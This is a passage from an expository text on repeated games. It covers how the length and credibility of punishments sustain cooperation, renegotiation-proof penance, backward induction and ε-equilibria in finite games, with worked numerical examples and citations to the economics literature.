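With a one-round punishment and δ = 0.9, S is 0.9 and the lowest output the firms can sustain is 35/27, or about 1.296. Each firm then earns 3.121, compared with 3.125 under full collusion. Although this punishment is too short to support full collusion, the firms still get about 99% of the profit that full collusion would have added to the Nash profit.

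The next table compares one round with permanent punishment at other discount factors. The shares are of the profit that full collusion adds.

| δ | Output, one round | Share kept | Output, permanent | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.599 | 30.0% | 1.592 | 32.7% |
| 0.3 | 1.491 | 66.5% | 1.437 | 79.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.410 | 85.2% | 1.275 | 99.7% |
| 0.9 | 1.296 | 98.8% | 1.250 | 100% |

The firms can sustain some output below 5/3 at every positive δ, so collusion never collapses completely. The length of the punishment matters most at intermediate values of δ, because very impatient firms ignore the later rounds and a single round is almost enough for very patient ones.

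### Paths that change over time

If the planned path varies from round to round, the gain and the loss vary too, so the condition must hold at each point of the path. The loss in each punishment round is what the player would have received in that round on the planned path, minus what they receive under punishment. Hao and colleagues need this version for revision games.

Recall the two players who take turns at exploiting each other in the running example, so that each alternates between 13 and 0. The player with an incentive to deviate is the one whose turn it is to cooperate and receive 0. By defecting, that player gets 1, so G is 1. Suppose that the retaliation lasts one round and that the calendar keeps running. The next round would have been the deviator's turn to receive 13, and the deviator gets 1 instead. The condition is

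1 ≤ 12δ, or δ ≥ 1/12.

The other player, who is supposed to defect, would give up 3 by cooperating and has no reason to do so.

Turn-taking can be sustained with a δ as low as 1/12, while mutual cooperation needs at least 1/4. The temptation to deviate is smaller, 1 instead of 3, and the first round of punishment takes away more, 12 instead of 9. But the players share only 13 per round instead of 20, and discounting makes the split very unequal. At δ = 0.2, the player who exploits first averages about 10.8 per round in present-value terms, and the other about 2.2. At δ = 1/12, the second player averages exactly 1, the same as under permanent defection. Below that, only permanent defection can be sustained.

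A second round of retaliation makes this scheme slightly weaker, because the deviator would have been exploited again in that round and mutual defection gives it 1 instead of 0. The condition becomes 12δ − δ² ≥ 1, which raises the minimum δ from 1/12 (about 0.0833) to 0.0839. A third round cancels another of the deviator's profitable turns and brings the threshold back to 1/12. Permanent punishment has the same threshold, so no length of retaliation is more effective than one round.

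If the players resume the path where they stopped, rather than at the point scheduled for that round, the minimum δ for one round of retaliation rises to about 0.092. With two rounds of retaliation, both rules resume the path at the same point, because two rounds are a full cycle. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) uses a scheme of this kind for sellers who alternate price promotions. After a deviation, each seller gets −2 for two rounds, and then the alternation resumes.

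When players take turns, a longer cycle can delay an offender's punishment. Muñoz-Garcia describes three senators who propose local spending projects in rotation. Each senator gains 100 when their own bill passes and loses 25 when another senator's bill passes. The calculation assumes that one vote against a bill is enough to defeat it. If a senator votes against a colleague's bill, the others defeat the offender's next bill and then cooperate again.

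A senator whose own turn comes next saves 25 by voting no and loses 100 one round later, so cooperating requires δ ≥ 1/4. If the turn is two rounds away, the punishment comes later and the temptation is larger, because a senator who has voted against one colleague will face retaliation anyway and may as well vote against the next. Cooperation then requires 100δ² ≥ 25 + 25δ, or δ of at least about 0.64. All three senators must be at least that patient for the rotation to hold, even though an offender loses only one bill.

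## Checking that the retaliation will be carried out

The length condition assumes that the players will carry out the punishment. We can check this assumption by applying the one-shot deviation test to the histories in which r, the number of punishment rounds left, is above 0.

### Punishing with the Nash action

When the punishment lasts a fixed number of rounds, a player's action in a punishment round has no effect on later play, so only the payoff in that round matters. Since the Nash action is a best reply to itself, no player can gain by choosing anything else.

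This argument doesn't depend on δ, the number of players or who the offender is. So a fixed-count punishment with the Nash action passes the test in every punishment round of any repeated game with observed actions, and only the length condition is left to check. The restarting count also passes if the punishment is the Nash action, because a player who disobeys loses 1 in the current round and delays the return to cooperation.

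### Why tit-for-tat fails

Tit-for-tat also punishes briefly, but its punishments depend only on the last round, so four kinds of history matter, one for each possible outcome of that round. The table gives a player's payoffs in the running example from following tit-for-tat and from deviating once, while the other player follows it throughout.

| Last round | Payoffs from obeying | Payoffs from departing once | Obeying is at least as good if |
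|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 10, 10, 10, 10, … | 13, 0, 13, 0, … | δ ≥ 0.3 |
| Only the other player defected | 13, 0, 13, 0, … | 10, 10, 10, 10, … | δ ≤ 0.3 |
| Only this player defected | 0, 13, 0, 13, … | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | δ ≥ 1/12 |
| Both defected | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 13, 0, 13, … | δ ≤ 1/12 |

The first two conditions both hold only at δ = 0.3 and the last two only at δ = 1/12, so no discount factor satisfies all four.

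The two values are equal only if defecting brings the same gain against a cooperator as against a defector. In the running example, these gains are 3 and 1. In the game in the MIT notes, both are 1, which is why tit-for-tat passes the check at a single value of δ.

The trouble is that tit-for-tat has no counter like r, so an offender answers the punishment as if it were a new offence.

### Punishments harsher than the Nash action

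A punishment harsher than the Nash action, such as the auction houses' 4% commission, deters more per round, but players no longer have an immediate interest in carrying it out.

Lecturers use a game with three actions to teach this point. Each player can cooperate, take the Nash action or take a harsh action that hurts both players. The table gives each player's payoff when both choose the same action, and the most that one player could get by choosing a different one.

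| Both players | Payoff to each | Best deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 | 15 |
| Take the Nash action | 7 | 7 |
| Take the harsh action | −15 | 0 |

The gain from deviating is 5, and each round of Nash punishment lowers the offender's payoff by 3. Grim trigger therefore requires 5 ≤ 3δ/(1−δ), or δ ≥ 5/8. At δ = 0.65, just above that threshold, a finite punishment must last at least six rounds, because the present value of the offender's loss is about 4.92 after five rounds and about 5.15 after six.

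One round of the harsh action lowers the offender's payoff by 25, which deters deviation whenever 25δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 1/5. But if the punishment lasts a fixed number of rounds, nobody would carry it out, because a player who refuses gets 0 instead of −15 and cooperation still resumes in the next round.

The restart rule supplies the missing reason. If either player disobeys, the punishment begins again. A player who obeys gets −15 now and 10 in the next round. A player who disobeys gets 0 now and −15 in the next round, and from then on the two sequences are the same. Obeying is at least as good if

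−15 + 10δ ≥ 0 − 15δ, or δ ≥ 3/5.

So a single harsh round sustains cooperation when δ is at least 3/5, slightly below the 5/8 that grim trigger needs. For δ between these two values, no Nash punishment of any length is enough.

Adding a second harsh round raises the threshold from 3/5 to about 0.775, although one set of lecture notes on this game remarks that it would lower it. The original deviation was already easy to deter at 3/5. The binding condition is that players must be willing to go through with the punishment, and a longer punishment makes them less willing because the return to cooperation is further away. With k harsh rounds, a player who disobeys in the first one gains 15 immediately but, k rounds later, gets −15 instead of 10. The player is therefore willing to obey only if 25δᵏ ≥ 15.

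| Punishment | Least δ to deter deviation | Least δ to carry it out | Least δ overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash action, six rounds | 0.642 | any | 0.642 |
| Nash action, permanent | 0.625 | any | 0.625 |
| Harsh action, one round | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Harsh action, two rounds | 0.171 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Harsh action, three rounds | 0.167 | 0.843 | 0.843 |

Harsh punishments therefore have a maximum length as well as a minimum. At δ = 0.9, players in this game would carry out four harsh rounds but not five.

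### The stick and the carrot

The harsh round followed by cooperation is a stick-and-carrot punishment. The harsh action is the stick, and the return to cooperation is the carrot that rewards players for carrying it out. Without that reward they would have no reason to play the harsh action, so permanent harsh play is not credible at any δ.

*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) gives the general theory. It describes a combination of strategies as a set of paths, one that the players intend to follow and others that serve as punishments. In the simplest version, each player has one punishment path, and the players switch to it whenever that player deviates from the intended path or from a punishment path. The restart rule is an example, because a player who deviates during their own punishment goes back to its beginning.

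Players can use the same punishment for every deviation by a given player, even though some deviations are more tempting than others. The punishment is the subgame perfect equilibrium that is worst for that player. The threat is credible because it is an equilibrium, and no other credible threat is harsher, so if any system of credible threats can hold the players to a path, this one can. Abreu calls a set of these worst punishments, one for each player, an optimal penal code.

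In the three-action game at δ = 3/5, the offender's payoffs from the start of the punishment have a present value of −15 + 10 × 0.6/0.4 = 0. The offender would also get 0 by defying the harsh action forever. A punishment that left the offender with less would fail, because the offender would defy it.

The argument depends on players moving simultaneously in each round. If a round consists of several moves, the others can respond to a deviation before the round is over, and a punishment tailored to the particular deviation sometimes sustains more cooperation. However, Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) show that stick-and-carrot penal codes remain sufficient in a large class of games in which circumstances change over time, if the players can make voluntary payments to each other.

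### When punishing costs more than being punished

In the three-action game, the harsh action hurts both players equally, but Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which a player who punishes alone suffers more than the offender. Two players each choose a mild or a harsh action. Each gets 1 if both choose mild and −1 if both choose harsh. If only one chooses harsh, that player gets −2 and the other gets 0.

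Suppose both players follow a public lottery that assigns them to be mild three times out of four and harsh otherwise, so each averages 0.5. Nobody would choose this plan over constant mildness, but the folk theorem covers every payoff above the minimax, which is 0 here. A player who is mild when assigned to be harsh gains 1. Under Aumann and Shapley's scheme, the other player then punishes alone, getting −2 per round while the offender gets 0.

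Without discounting, two rounds of punishment offset the offender's gain. Each round takes 0.5 from the target but 2.5 from the punisher, so a punisher who refuses to carry out those two rounds must face at least 11 rounds of punishment to make refusing unprofitable. Anyone who refuses to administer those 11 rounds must face 56, and the next level requires 281. The series can continue because players who don't discount can be threatened with punishments of any size. With discounting, even permanent punishment imposes a limited total loss, so at some level the threat is too weak to deter refusal, however close δ is to 1.

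Fudenberg and Maskin's restarting count avoids this series of ever longer punishments because both players choose the harsh action, and in this example one round of punishment is enough. A player who deviates from the plan gains 1 and then gets −1 instead of 0.5 in the next round, so players have no incentive to deviate if 1.5δ ≥ 1. Disobeying during the punishment brings the same gain and the same loss, so the whole scheme works if δ ≥ 2/3.

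With three or more players, this solution may be unavailable because no combination of actions holds down everyone's payoff at once. In another of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, three players each choose between two actions, and all three get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other. Yet every subgame perfect equilibrium gives the players an average payoff of at least 1/4, for every δ.

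To see why, let α be the lowest average payoff in any equilibrium. Whatever the three players are supposed to do in the first round, even if they randomise, at least one has a reply that yields 1/4 or more in that round. After deviating, this player still averages at least α in later rounds, because play continues with some equilibrium. So α must be at least (1−δ)/4 + δα, which gives α ≥ 1/4. Because the players always receive identical payoffs, the group cannot punish one player alone or reward the others for punishing.

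If payoffs can vary independently, rewards are possible. Fudenberg and Maskin then use a scheme in three stages.

- The players follow the planned path until someone deviates.
- The others hold the offender to the minimax payoff for long enough to cancel the gain.
- All players move to a new path that gives everyone except the offender a small bonus. If anyone deviates during the punishment or afterwards, the punishment starts again with the new offender as its target.

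A punisher who refuses becomes the next target and permanently loses the bonus. Suppose punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 5 per round for four rounds, and the bonus then adds 0.5 per round. At δ = 0.9, the loss has a present value of about 17 and the bonus only about 3. At δ = 0.99, the figures are about 20 and 48, so the bonus alone is enough to justify punishing. This happens because the value of a permanent bonus grows without limit as δ approaches 1, while the loss from four rounds of punishing stays below 20.

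This does not quite meet the earlier definition of limited retaliation because, after the finite punishment, the players do not return to the original path and the offender remains a little worse off permanently.

A further difficulty arises if the minimax punishment requires the punishers to randomise. A player will randomise only if indifferent between the actions involved, so later payoffs must offset any difference in what those actions earn now. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) proves that this offset must be tuned exactly to the discount factor δ. The paper studies strategies that remain equilibria at every sufficiently high δ. Such strategies cannot rely on a precise value of δ, so the paper finds a smaller set of sustainable payoffs than the usual folk theorem does.

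### Communities with changing partners

Willingness to punish is also a problem in groups whose members keep changing partners. In *Cooperation in Temporary Partnerships*, Camera and Gioffré (2024) study a population that is randomly re-paired every T rounds. Each pair plays a Prisoner's Dilemma, and players see only what happens in their own pair. The victim can't punish a partner who defects in the last round of their partnership, so the rest of the community has to do it without knowing who defected.

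Under a grim sanction, anyone who sees a defection defects forever against everybody. Defection then spreads from pair to pair until all cooperation ends. The threat strongly deters the first defection, but the players who are supposed to spread defection may not want to. Suppose 20 players are in partnerships of four rounds. Each player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 1 + g and the partner gets −6.

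Soon after the first defection, only two players know of it. When one of them meets a new partner, the chance that this partner still cooperates is 18/19. The grim sanction requires defecting at once, for 1 + g now and nothing afterwards. But cooperating in the first round and defecting in the second would bring 1 and then 1 + g. The only risk is the loss of 6 if the partner is the other player who knows. Camera and Gioffré's condition for punishing at once becomes

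δ ≤ (g + 1/3)/(1 + g).

With g = 0.1, players whose δ is above about 0.39 would rather delay. Patience weakens the punishment here, although it makes cooperation easier to sustain in every other scheme so far.

The alternative is a cyclical sanction. If one partner alone defects in the third round, for example, both defect for the rest of that partnership, and each of them then defects in the third round of every later partnership. Partners who both apply the sanction cooperate in the other three rounds. The sanction still spreads and never ends, but it destroys only a quarter of the cooperation, so players lose less by applying it.

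In this numerical example, the grim sanction cannot sustain full cooperation at any δ once g exceeds about 0.32, but the cyclical sanction can if the players are patient enough. It needs that patience because it is milder and leaves an offender with higher future payoffs. For small g, the grim sanction works for fairly impatient players and the cyclical one for patient players.

### The renegotiation objection

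Subgame perfection rules out threats that a single player would abandon, but not threats that all the players would like to abandon together. In the running example with k = 1, both players are supposed to respond to a deviation by defecting for one round, earning 1 each, and then cooperating again. If they could talk first, each would prefer to skip the punishment and get 10. The victim has already lost the 10 from the previous round and gains nothing by punishing.

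Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, consider such punishments implausible. Players who believe they can cooperate after a punishment have no evident reason to think they can't cooperate before it. A player who expects forgiveness will cheat, gain 3 and propose skipping the punishment, so the threat no longer supports cooperation. The objection applies to grim trigger, where the players would give up 9 each in every later round, and to the harsh round in the three-action game, where they would give up 25 each. A short Nash retaliation wastes less, but it is still worse for both players than skipping it.

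Farrell and Maskin formalize the objection by calling a subgame perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is strictly better for both players than another. Permanent defection meets this requirement because every history leads to the same continuation. Limited retaliation by mutual defection does not, because both players do better in the continuation with r = 0 than in any with r above 0.

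Farrell and Maskin let past play select among continuations as long as the players disagree about which is better. They do not treat all past play as irrelevant, because that would rule out every threat, including credible ones. Other theorists model the renegotiation itself as a move in the game. If one player proposes to skip the punishment and the other refuses, the continuation may then be worse for the proposer and better for the player who refused, so even a wasteful punishment may survive.

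### Penance

Farrell's early notes claimed that cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would not survive if punishments had to be renegotiation-proof. Van Damme's *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1986, published 1989) showed that it does. The victim profits from the punishment, because the offender cooperates while the victim defects. Both players then return to the planned path.

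In the running example, suppose player 2 defects in round 3. In round 4, player 2 does penance by cooperating while player 1 defects, and in round 5 both cooperate again. If player 2 defects in round 4 instead, the penance starts again in round 5. If player 1 fails to defect in round 4, player 1 becomes the offender and owes penance instead. The table compares this punishment with one round of mutual defection.

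| Retaliation in round 4 | Player 1, rounds 3 and 4 | Player 2, rounds 3 and 4 | Least δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 0 + 1 = 1 | 13 + 1 = 14 | 0.333 |
| Player 2 does penance | 0 + 13 = 13 | 13 + 0 = 13 | 0.300 |

The threshold of 0.3 comes from checking three choices. A player on the planned path who defects gains 3 now but then gets 0 instead of 10, so obeying requires 10δ ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 0.3. An offender who refuses penance gets 1 instead of 0 now but then gets 0 instead of 10, so doing penance requires only 10δ ≥ 1. The victim gets 13 by punishing and 10 by forgiving, so needs no further incentive to punish.

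If player 2 now proposes to skip the penance, player 1 refuses, because player 1 gets 13 during the penance and only 10 from cooperation. Penance followed by cooperation always yields a mixture of the outcomes (13, 0) and (10, 10), and in any such mixture neither player can get more unless the other gets less. There is therefore no other arrangement that both would prefer, so the scheme also survives if the players may consider arrangements outside the original agreement.

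The "naive" strategies described earlier could not keep the offender cooperating during punishment. Here the offender cooperates because refusing would leave it worse off. Penance resembles the first round of retaliation under tit-for-tat, except that the offender does not retaliate afterwards.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, credit van Damme with the result that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is renegotiation-proof at exactly the discount factors at which it is subgame perfect. In their example, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. One round of penance sustains cooperation when the discount factor δ is at least 1/3, which is also the threshold for grim trigger.

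In the running example, one round of penance sustains cooperation only if δ ≥ 0.3, whereas grim trigger needs only δ ≥ 0.25. Two full rounds do not work between these values, because an offender would accept them only if 10δ² ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.316, the same difficulty as with a second harsh round. A public lottery can produce a punishment whose severity lies between one round and two. At δ = 1/4, suppose each round of penance leads to another with probability 2/3 and to cooperation otherwise. The offender's average payoff from the start of the penance is then 1, the same as under permanent defection, which is just enough to deter cheating and to make the offender comply.

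### Where penance falls short

Penance requires actions that keep the offender's payoff low while giving the victim at least as much as the planned path does. According to Farrell and Maskin, sufficiently patient players can sustain a pair of payoffs if, for each player as offender, some combination of actions keeps the offender's best-reply payoff below their planned payoff and gives the other player at least their own planned payoff. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found a mistaken step in the proof, but correcting it leaves the conditions unchanged.

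Two firms that choose quantities can usually meet these conditions. Suppose their joint profit under full collusion is 1 and they share it equally. After a deviation, the offender produces nothing and the victim serves the whole market, earning 1 instead of 1/2. The offender could earn at most 1/4 by producing anyway, which is less than the 1/2 it earns under collusion, so a patient offender accepts the punishment. In Farrell and Maskin's market with linear demand and no production costs, full collusion can be sustained as long as each firm's share of the profit is above 1/9.

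Credible retaliation is harder to arrange under price competition, because if the victim charges any single price, the offender can undercut it slightly and take nearly all the profit meant for the victim. The victim has to randomise its price so that the offender can't be sure of undercutting it, which lowers the victim's own profit. Full collusion then survives only if each firm gets more than about 0.318 of the total profit. An arrangement that gives one firm three quarters of the market is therefore open to renegotiation under price competition, although it would not be under quantity competition.

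In some games, penance is impossible. Farrell and Maskin use a version of stone, paper, scissors in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they choose the same. However the players randomise, an offender's best reply earns at least as much as the punisher does. The punisher therefore can't profit while keeping the offender's payoff low, and the only renegotiation-proof payoffs are those of the one-round Nash equilibrium, 1/3 each.

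## Games with a known last round

Every scheme so far needs later rounds in which to punish. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, and if the players know in advance which round that is, the threat of punishment fails in all the earlier rounds too.

### Working back from the end

Suppose two players play the running example 20 times and both know this. In round 20 both defect, whatever has happened before, because defecting gives a higher payoff and no rounds follow. In round 19 they know that both will defect in round 20 whatever they do now, so cooperating earns no later reward and defecting brings no later punishment. Both therefore defect in round 19 too. The same reasoning applies to round 18, and so on back to round 1.

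This argument, called backward induction, leaves only one subgame perfect equilibrium, in which both players defect after every history. The result holds for any finite number of rounds and any level of patience, even if the players do not discount at all. It also holds if the players are unsure when the game will end but know a date by which it must be over.

Backward induction works the same way for any stage game with a single Nash equilibrium. In *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, Rasmusen (2005) applies it to a chain store that faces a new entrant in each of 20 markets, one after another. The store will share the 20th market, since no entrants remain to be scared off. Fighting in the 19th market would therefore deter no one, and the same reasoning rules out fighting in every earlier market. Economists call this result the chain-store paradox, after a 1978 article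 by Selten, since it seems that the store should fight the first entrant to scare off the other 19.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the conclusion is stronger, because every Nash equilibrium, even one that rests on empty threats, leads to defection in every round. The chain store game, by contrast, has another Nash equilibrium, in which the store threatens to fight every entrant and nobody enters. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, explain when such equilibria are impossible. If the stage equilibrium gives each player no more than the minimax payoff, the others cannot make a defector worse off, even with a threat they would never carry out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection gives each player 1, the minimax payoff. In the chain store game, an entrant who shares a market also gets 1, but the store could hold it to 0 by fighting.

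### Stage games with several equilibria

If the stage game has more than one Nash equilibrium, the players can choose between them in the last round according to what happened earlier. Suppose we add a third action, compromise, to the running example. Each player gets 5 if both choose it and 0 if only one does.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 compromises |
|---|---|---|---|
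| Player 1 cooperates | 10, 10 | 0, 13 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 defects | 13, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 compromises | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

Mutual defection and mutual compromise are both Nash equilibria of a single round. In a game of two rounds, the players can agree to cooperate in round 1, then compromise in round 2 if both cooperated and defect if either did not. Either way, their actions in round 2 are best replies to each other, so the threat to defect is credible. A player who keeps the agreement gets 10 + 5δ and one who defects in round 1 gets 13 + δ, so cooperation holds in round 1 if δ ≥ 3/4.

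In a longer game, the same device supports a true limited retaliation strategy. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the players plan to cooperate in rounds 1 to 99 and compromise in round 100. After any deviation, both defect for one round and then return to the plan. A player who defects in round 99 loses 4 in the next round, and one who defects earlier loses 9, so δ ≥ 3/4 is again enough. Each player averages 9.95 per round. Less patient players can compromise in the last two rounds and retaliate for two rounds, which changes the condition to 4δ + 4δ² ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 1/2.

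Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved the general result that, under weak conditions, players in a long enough game can come as close as they like to any feasible average payoffs above the minimax. According to Milchtaich and Weiss, it is enough that each player gets different payoffs in two of the stage equilibria and, with three or more players, that payoffs can vary independently. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, found the exact condition, which is weaker because not every player needs to have something to lose at the end. If some do, the others can hold them to actions outside the stage equilibria, and this may create something to lose for the remaining players too.

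These schemes are open to the renegotiation objection. After a defection in the two-round game, both players would rather compromise for 5 than defect for 1, and they could agree to compromise without any further threat. A player who expects this will defect in round 1. Benoit and Krishna (1993) show in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* that as the game gets longer, the payoffs that survive renegotiation shrink to a single point or to a connected set of efficient payoffs. In this example they shrink to (5, 5), because the players can never agree to carry out a punishment and so compromise in every round.

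### Tolerating small gains

The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one stage equilibrium, so cooperation in a game with a known end requires weakening the theory's assumptions. In *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980), Roy Radner assumed that firms are satisfied with strategies that earn almost as much as a best reply. The result is an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. Radner found that such firms can collude if their industry lasts long enough.

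Whether a gain is small depends on when the player measures it. With grim trigger and δ = 0.9, the most tempting deviation in the running example is to defect in the last round, which gains 3 when measured in that round. Discounted to the start of the game, this gain is worth about 0.41 if the game has 20 rounds and 0.017 if it has 50. A long enough game brings the discounted gain below any ε > 0.

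Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, therefore distinguish two requirements. Both limit the gain from deviating after any history to ε, but the gain is measured from the start of the game in an ex ante perfect ε-equilibrium and at the moment of deviation in a contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium. In the running example, if ε is below 1 and players do not randomise, only constant defection meets the contemporaneous requirement, however long the game. Radner also considered measuring the gain at the moment of deviation, but averaged over the remaining rounds. A gain of 3 then counts as 0.06 with 50 rounds to go and as 3 in the last round.

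Mailath and colleagues doubt that the ex ante version describes sensible players. In it, player 1 carefully calculates that cooperating is nearly optimal as long as player 2 sticks to the strategy, but apparently overlooks that player 2 will later have a substantial reason to abandon it. If instead both players committed irrevocably at the start, it is hard to see why their strategies should have to be reasonable after every history.

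For strategies without randomisation, the contemporaneous version is equivalent to exact subgame perfection in some game whose payoffs differ from the original ones by at most ε/2. To justify cooperation in the last round of the running example this way, we would have to change the payoffs of 10 and 13 to 11.5 each, which removes the temptation to defect.

### Bounds on the retaliation

Parilina and colleagues combine ε-equilibrium with the strategy that forgives one deviation. They extend the result of *Approximate equilibrium in a finitely repeated "Prisoner's dilemma"* (Pisareva and Parilina, 2024) from identical players to unequal ones. A known last round sets both a lower and an upper limit on the retaliation, and each limit comes from a separate rule.

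The punishment must last long enough that the deviator does not profit. This lower limit is the length condition from the infinitely repeated game, with the deviator's own discount factor and temptation.

The upper limit comes from the rule that the victim must want to resume cooperation. When the retaliation is over, the victim could cooperate until the end or defect immediately. Defecting is a second deviation, which the strategy never forgives, so both players would defect in every remaining round. If n rounds are left when cooperation resumes, the victim compares a gain of G now with a loss of L in each of the next n − 1 rounds. This is the length condition with the rest of the game in place of the retaliation. If n is too small, the total loss doesn't outweigh the gain from defecting.

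Let Kᵢ be the minimum length for the deviator before rounding up, and Kⱼ the same quantity for the victim. After a deviation in round t of a game with T rounds, the retaliation length k must satisfy

Kᵢ ≤ k ≤ T − t − 1 − Kⱼ.

The upper bound on the length of retaliation falls by one for each round later that the deviation occurs. A later deviation leaves fewer rounds to divide between retaliation and cooperation, and the victim always needs the same number of cooperative rounds at the end.

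The main example is a 20-round game between the pair described earlier, with discount factors of 0.9 for player 1 and 0.45 for player 2. Mutual cooperation gives each player 10, mutual defection gives each 3, and a lone defector gets 15 while the other player gets 1. Before rounding, the minimum punishment lengths are 0.785 rounds for player 1 and 2.584 for player 2.

If player 1 deviates in round 1, 19 rounds remain. Player 2 needs at least four rounds of cooperation after the retaliation, because defecting in the first of them is unprofitable only if three rounds of defection follow. The retaliation can therefore last at most 15 rounds, and one is enough to deter player 1. If player 2 deviates in round 1 instead, the retaliation must last at least three rounds, but it can last up to 17 because player 1 needs only two rounds of cooperation afterwards.

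| Round of the deviation | Allowed lengths if player 1 deviates | Allowed lengths if player 2 deviates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 15 | 3 to 17 |
| 2 | 1 to 14 | 3 to 16 |
| 10 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 8 |
| 14 | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| 15 | 1 | 3 |
| 16 to 20 | none | none |

Both columns end at round 15, and Parilina and colleagues prove that the columns for the two players always end in the same round. In this example, a deviation by player 1 requires one round of retaliation and four of cooperation, and a deviation by player 2 requires three of retaliation and two of cooperation, so both total five rounds. After a deviation in round 16 or later, no retaliation length satisfies both rules, and the players defect until the end.

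The rules do not require the offender to prefer resuming cooperation. Suppose player 2 deviates in round 1 and the retaliation lasts the full 17 rounds, so cooperation resumes in round 19. Player 2 would get 10 + 4.5 = 14.5 by cooperating in the last two rounds, but 15 + 1.35 = 16.35 by defecting in both. If the offender had to pass the same test as the victim, no retaliation against player 2 could last more than 15 rounds, and none would be possible after round 13.

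### Is the approximation good enough?

Even with retaliation lengths that satisfy both rules, the strategies are not an exact equilibrium, because either player gains 5 by defecting in round 20. Discounted to the start of the game at player 1's rate, this gain is 0.9¹⁹ × 5, or about 0.675. Parilina and colleagues show that the strategies form an ex ante perfect ε-equilibrium for any ε of at least this size. By comparison, player 1 gets 87.8 from cooperating throughout. If the gain is instead measured in round 20, the required ε is 5, the full gain from defecting in a one-round game. Without discounting, the required ε is 5 by either measure.

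The ex ante figure also has the strange effect of making player 2, who cares least about the future, appear closest to perfect behaviour, because the same gain of 5 is worth only about a millionth when discounted at player 2's rate. And a tolerance of 0.675 rules out almost nothing that player 2 might do. Payoffs in this game lie between 1 and 15, so from round 6 onward no change of strategy can alter player 2's payoffs by more than about 0.47 as measured from the start, and any behaviour by player 2 would be acceptable.

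Flesch and Predtetchinski (2015), in *On refinements of subgame perfect ε-equilibrium*, argue that the tolerated gain from deviating should shrink as play proceeds, partly because the rest of the game gets simpler and players should find it easier to see what is best. By that standard, a mistake is least excusable in round 20, when a player only has to choose between 10 and 15.

None of this results from limiting the retaliation. Grim trigger would need the same tolerance in this game, because it can't punish a defection in the last round either.

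Parilina and colleagues also mistakenly state that, in a finite game, strategies form a subgame perfect ε-equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε from a single departure after any history. The claim is true when ε is zero, because a player can drop the departures in a longer plan one by one without loss. When ε is positive, dropping each departure may lower the player's payoff by up to ε, and these losses can add up to more than ε.

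Suppose, as a counterexample, that both players cooperate in all 20 rounds whatever happens. With the payoffs above, a single defection gains 5 and has no consequences, so these strategies pass the one-shot test at ε = 5. But a player with a discount factor of 0.9 who defects in every round gains 5 each time, for a total present value of 43.9. An ε-equilibrium has to limit the gain from every change of strategy, as in Flesch and Predtetchinski's definition. In general, if a single departure gains at most ε when it occurs, a change of strategy with n rounds left can gain up to ε(1 + δ + … + δⁿ⁻¹).

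The result for limited retaliation still holds because the strategy prevents gains from accumulating. A first deviation in rounds 1 to 15 brings no net profit, because of the rule on the deviator. A second deviation, or a first one after round 15, leads to defection until the end. Any plan therefore contains at most one profitable deviation, which gains the most, 5, in the last round. The bounds of 0.675 and 5 thus hold for plans of any complexity.

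### Removing the temptation in the last round

The players can change the last round's payoffs instead of tolerating a gain from defecting in it. In the running example, each could set aside 3 of the 10 earned in the next-to-last round and collect it in the last round if both cooperate to the end. Cooperating in the last round then brings 13, the same as defecting. In the next-to-last round, a player who cooperates and sets aside the 3 gets 7 and then 13, while one who defects gets 13 and then 1. If the players do not discount, neither has any reason to defect, although they have only moved their own money from one round to the next.

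*An efficient payment scheme for sustaining cooperation in finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour, 2025) develops this idea for games of any length. The scheme can pay out only what the players have earned so far, and it must pay out everything by the end. In every round, each player's remaining payments must be worth at least as much as the best deviation. An earlier scheme by the same researchers held back most of the money until the last round, whereas this one holds back only as much as necessary.

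Their example has 15 rounds without discounting. Mutual cooperation gives each player 7, mutual defection gives each 3, and a lone defector gets 10 while the other player gets 0. The table shows each player's payoffs under permanent punishment and under the longest limited retaliation allowed.

| Round | 1 to 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent punishment | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 10 |
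| Limited retaliation | 7 | 3 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 10 |

Both schedules add up to 105, the full value of cooperation. The schedule under limited retaliation jumps in round 12 because that is the last round in which a deviation can be forgiven. A player who defects in round 12 gets 10, then 3 in one round of retaliation, then 7 twice, for a total of 27. One who defects in round 13 gets only 10 + 3 + 3 = 16. The scheme therefore pays extra in round 12, using the 4 per player it saved in round 11.

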